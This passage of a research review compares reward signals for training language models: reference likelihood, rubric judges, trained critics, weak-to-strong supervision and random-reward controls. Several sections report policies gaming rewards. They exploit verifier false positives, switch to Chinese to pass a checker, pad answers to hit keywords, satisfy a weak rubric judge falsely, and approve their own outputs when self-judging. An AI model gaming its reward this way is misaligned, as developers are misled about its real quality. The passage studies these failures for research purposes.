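| Existing documents | A large supply of answers at little cost | False or outdated statements, and gaps in what people write down |
| Later events | Facts that nobody knew when the question was asked | Luck, leaked outcomes and a narrow range of questions |
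| A stronger model | Cheap answers on almost any topic | That model's mistakes and style |
| A weaker model | Some supervision where nothing stronger exists | More mistakes, often with a pattern |
| The policy's own samples | A comparison of its different attempts | Mistakes that most attempts share |

Expert answers can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, have wrong reference solutions, and that 62% of a sample of database-query questions have annotation errors.

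*ARES* (2026) turns existing documents into questions with scoring criteria. In one experiment, it compares three simpler rewards on the same questions. A reward based on the reference answer scored highest on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, with 50.1, compared with 46.0 for a general rubric and 44.4 for a judge without a reference. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as word limits, it scored only 10.5, compared with 45.7 for the rubric and 34.2 for the judge. Averaged over HealthBench and the other five tests, all three rewards scored between 52.1 and 52.8. Documents apparently supply facts well, but they rarely show how to follow an unusual instruction.

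The most independent reference answers come from events that happen after the model makes its forecast. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to forecast real events and rewarded it once the outcomes were known. Its Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, improved by 27%, and it forecast better than a Qwen3 model seven times its size. The training used proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best average score when they report the probabilities they actually believe. The log-probability of the outcome is one such rule, but the plain probability rewards overconfidence.

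*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates training questions from daily news and discusses two known pitfalls of forecasting tests. Online searches can reveal the outcome of a past event, and questions from prediction markets cover an unrepresentative range of topics. A supervisor also has to wait for the outcome, which may take decades for a question about climate or drug safety.

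Many references that look like expert answers come from stronger models. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used references from GPT-4o-mini. When they switched to the open-weight Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model's average on five open-ended tests fell from 26.7 to 24.8 after supervised fine-tuning, and from 31.1 to 28.9 with their reference-based reward. The quality of the policy therefore depends on the quality of the model that writes the references.

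The policy can supply its own references. In *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a frozen copy of the starting model combines several of the policy's answers into one. The combined answer differed from the majority on 5–15% of questions, and it was sometimes right when every sampled answer was wrong. The method scores the policy by answer matching or a rubric instead of likelihood. It needs no human reference, but nothing outside the model can correct a mistake that all the attempts share.

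### Trading wrongful acceptances for wrongful rejections

A supervisor choosing between a reference and a judge is partly choosing which mistakes to risk. In their October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi distinguish false positives, where a verifier accepts a wrong answer, from false negatives, where it rejects a right one. If their rates are $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ and the errors are random, the useful part of the training signal shrinks by the factor

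$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.50.

False positives do more harm than false negatives. In a programming experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the final score was 20.8 with a perfect verifier. With $J$ at 0.3, it fell to 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The gap can be much wider when the policy learns to trigger false positives.

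According to Gupta and Joshi, VeriFree avoids the false positives of a model verifier but accepts the false negatives of exact matching. This seems preferable for short answers, since a false negative usually removes a training signal, while an exploitable false positive rewards bad behaviour. But policies also adapt to false negatives. In one study, a policy began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. A policy trained with VeriFree may similarly learn to use the reference's wording.

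The trade-off also depends on what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive. VeriFree still has false positives by that standard, because an unsound reasoning trace can make the reference answer likely. Their evidence is also of little use for judging tasks without checkers, since most of the studies concern mathematics and 44 of the 46 that train a policy use a Qwen model.

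### Compared with judges and rubrics

Jiang and colleagues compared RLPR with several alternatives on open-ended requests. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same 10,000 questions and Qwen2.5 base models. The rubric judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the reward model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on preferences.

| Training | Open-ended average (3B) | Open-ended average (7B) |
|---|---|---|
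| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Fine-tuning on ten times as many answers | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues' reward | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLPR was less than a point ahead of fine-tuning on the same amount of data, and slightly behind the rubric judge. It didn't save time either, since a training step took 6.4% longer than with random rewards, compared with 6.1% for the rubric judge and 8.3% for the reward model. The score differences are too small to settle which reward is best, but they give little support to the idea that rewarding likelihood gets much more out of a reference than imitating it does.

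Jiang and colleagues propose a reward that uses the same references differently. A language model picks out keywords, about 15% of the reference text, and a program checks how many appear in the policy's answer in the right order. Short programs also check the length and format. Replacing the chosen keywords with random words from the reference lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average score from 31.1 to 27.0, close to RLPR's score. When the reward ignored keyword order, the average fell to 17.8 because the policy learned to write long answers that mentioned everything.

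A small average lead can hide problems with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At each checkpoint, three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

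A stronger judge didn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Models that assessed the responses without a rubric still preferred the untrained model's to those of the model trained with the stronger judge. The trained model's responses covered more points but were less accurate, relevant and concise. A reference answer can reward omissions in a similar way, since it doesn't show which of its sentences matter or what a good answer should avoid.

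Mahmoud and colleagues also used likelihood as a warning signal. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those responses were without the rubric. This gap shrank as the policy improved, and in all four runs it correlated with the stronger models' scores at 0.91 or more. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within about 100 steps of when real quality peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

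Rubrics can be used for some tasks where reference answers can't. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses a checklist written from the request alone, so nobody has to produce a model answer. Training on such checklists raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points. But when the policy judged itself without safeguards, it learned to approve almost everything, a failure that a fixed reference prevents, and its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

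### Compared with a trained critic

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses references to train a critic. Its method, RARO, shows the critic an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question. The critic earns a reward for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns one when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Both earn a partial reward if the critic declares a tie. The same model plays both roles and is trained on them together, so the critic keeps adapting to the policy.

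RARO was tested on Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), general mathematics problems from the DeepMath collection, and poetry. The likelihood baseline is the better of a log-probability reward and a perplexity reward. GPT-5 judged the poems, and the last column shows how often it preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Training | Countdown (1.5B) | DeepMath (7B) | Poetry wins (7B) |
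|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Reference likelihood | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| Trained critic | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Answer checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | |

The critic beat reference likelihood and fine-tuning on every task, but the answer checker did better still on the two tasks where one was available. Cai and colleagues suggest that likelihood failed on Countdown because the starting model's probabilities contained too little information. A puzzle can also have several solutions, and the likelihood reward credits only the stored one, while the critic can accept others that work. The critic's ability to accept different answers matters even more in poetry.

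The baseline didn't include VeriFree's probability reward or RLPR's mean, which handle short answers differently, so the result doesn't cover every likelihood method. RARO made better use of the references in these experiments, but it also requires an expert answer for every question, so it can't be used on questions that experts can't answer.

### Surpassing the author

On a single question, no answer can score higher on reference likelihood than the reference itself. But a policy can still become more accurate than the expert who wrote the references if the expert's mistakes are random. Suppose the expert is right 70% of the time and otherwise gives one of three wrong answers, each 10% of the time, with nothing in the question to predict which. A policy that always gives the right answer earns an average probability reward of 0.70, while one that gives each answer as often as the expert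 does earns only 0.52 ($0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2$). The log-probability reward favours matching the expert's frequencies, but the policy's most probable answer is still right every time.

If the policy can predict mistakes in the reference answers from the question, both rewards favour repeating them. This makes references from a weaker model risky. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers replaced correct references with a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

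The best-known evidence that a model can surpass its supervisor comes from supervised fine-tuning. As *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, and GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2 on a range of language tasks. Researchers measure such results by the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0% means the student only matches its weak teacher and 100% means it does as well as if trained on correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports 61%, 27% and −11% for an established method on three question-answering datasets with GPT-2 as the teacher. Using the labels more selectively raised these to 65%, 35% and 15%. Students therefore often recover little of the gap and sometimes do worse than their teachers.

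For likelihood rewards, the closest test is the poetry experiment, where the trained model beat the expert in 3.9% of comparisons. Even the critic-trained model lost most of the time. Jayalath and colleagues got more encouraging results with references made from the policy's own samples. Their models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, often learned to write better answers than the combined ones they initially learned from, and they kept improving until their samples became too similar to learn from. That experiment used rubrics and answer matching, so it doesn't show that likelihood would work as well.

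Other methods do not use the weak supervisor's answer as the target. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model generates comments on the strong model's answers, and the strong model learns to produce, without the comments, the answers it would have given with them. This may help where nobody can write a reference. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) uses a weak teacher only to speed up learning from a verifier, because imitating the teacher might impose the teacher's limits on the student. This method still needs a checker.

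### Gains from random rewards

A model's score can rise even when the reward contains no information about correctness. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues (2025) that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers. Yang and colleagues note that rewarding format alone can also help some models. So an improvement over the starting model is weak evidence that reference likelihood measured anything useful.

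Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes it to contamination: the model's training data included the test problems. On newly generated calculations, the same Qwen model improved steadily only with correct rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines clipping, the limit that training algorithms place on each update, and finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

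Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on synthetic problems, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. They trained two checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on identical traces with identical random rewards. When the traces came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 2.9. They conclude that training can bring out abilities a model already has, even without feedback about correctness. Some of their most striking results are the best of many runs. One run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain in its group was 4.5 points.

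Jiang and colleagues included a random-reward control in their comparison. On open-ended requests, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 27.5 with RLPR and 11.0 with random rewards, so the reference clearly mattered. On MATH, the same model rose from 54.0 to 58.7 with RLPR but to 59.7 with random rewards, so the gain there is not evidence that RLPR helped.

The main comparisons for VeriFree, RLPR and RARO have no such control. The VeriFree and RLPR groups also trained Llama models, a family in which Shao and colleagues saw little or no benefit from random rewards. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing several model families, adding random-reward and format-reward baselines, and using tests newer than the model. For reference likelihood, researchers could also pair each question with another question's reference answer, which would keep the style of the references but remove the information about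 which answer is right.

### Use by major laboratories

The systems from large companies that Yang and colleagues describe mostly use verifiers, reward models and rubrics. ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking compares answers with references through a verifier and uses a learned reward model for open-ended tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses explicit evaluation criteria, and DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a model to judge whether proofs are complete and rigorous. None of these three systems, all from 2025, is described as using a reference-likelihood reward. NVIDIA researchers tested RLP on a checkpoint of one of the company's models, but that experiment doesn't establish that NVIDIA uses the method in its released models.
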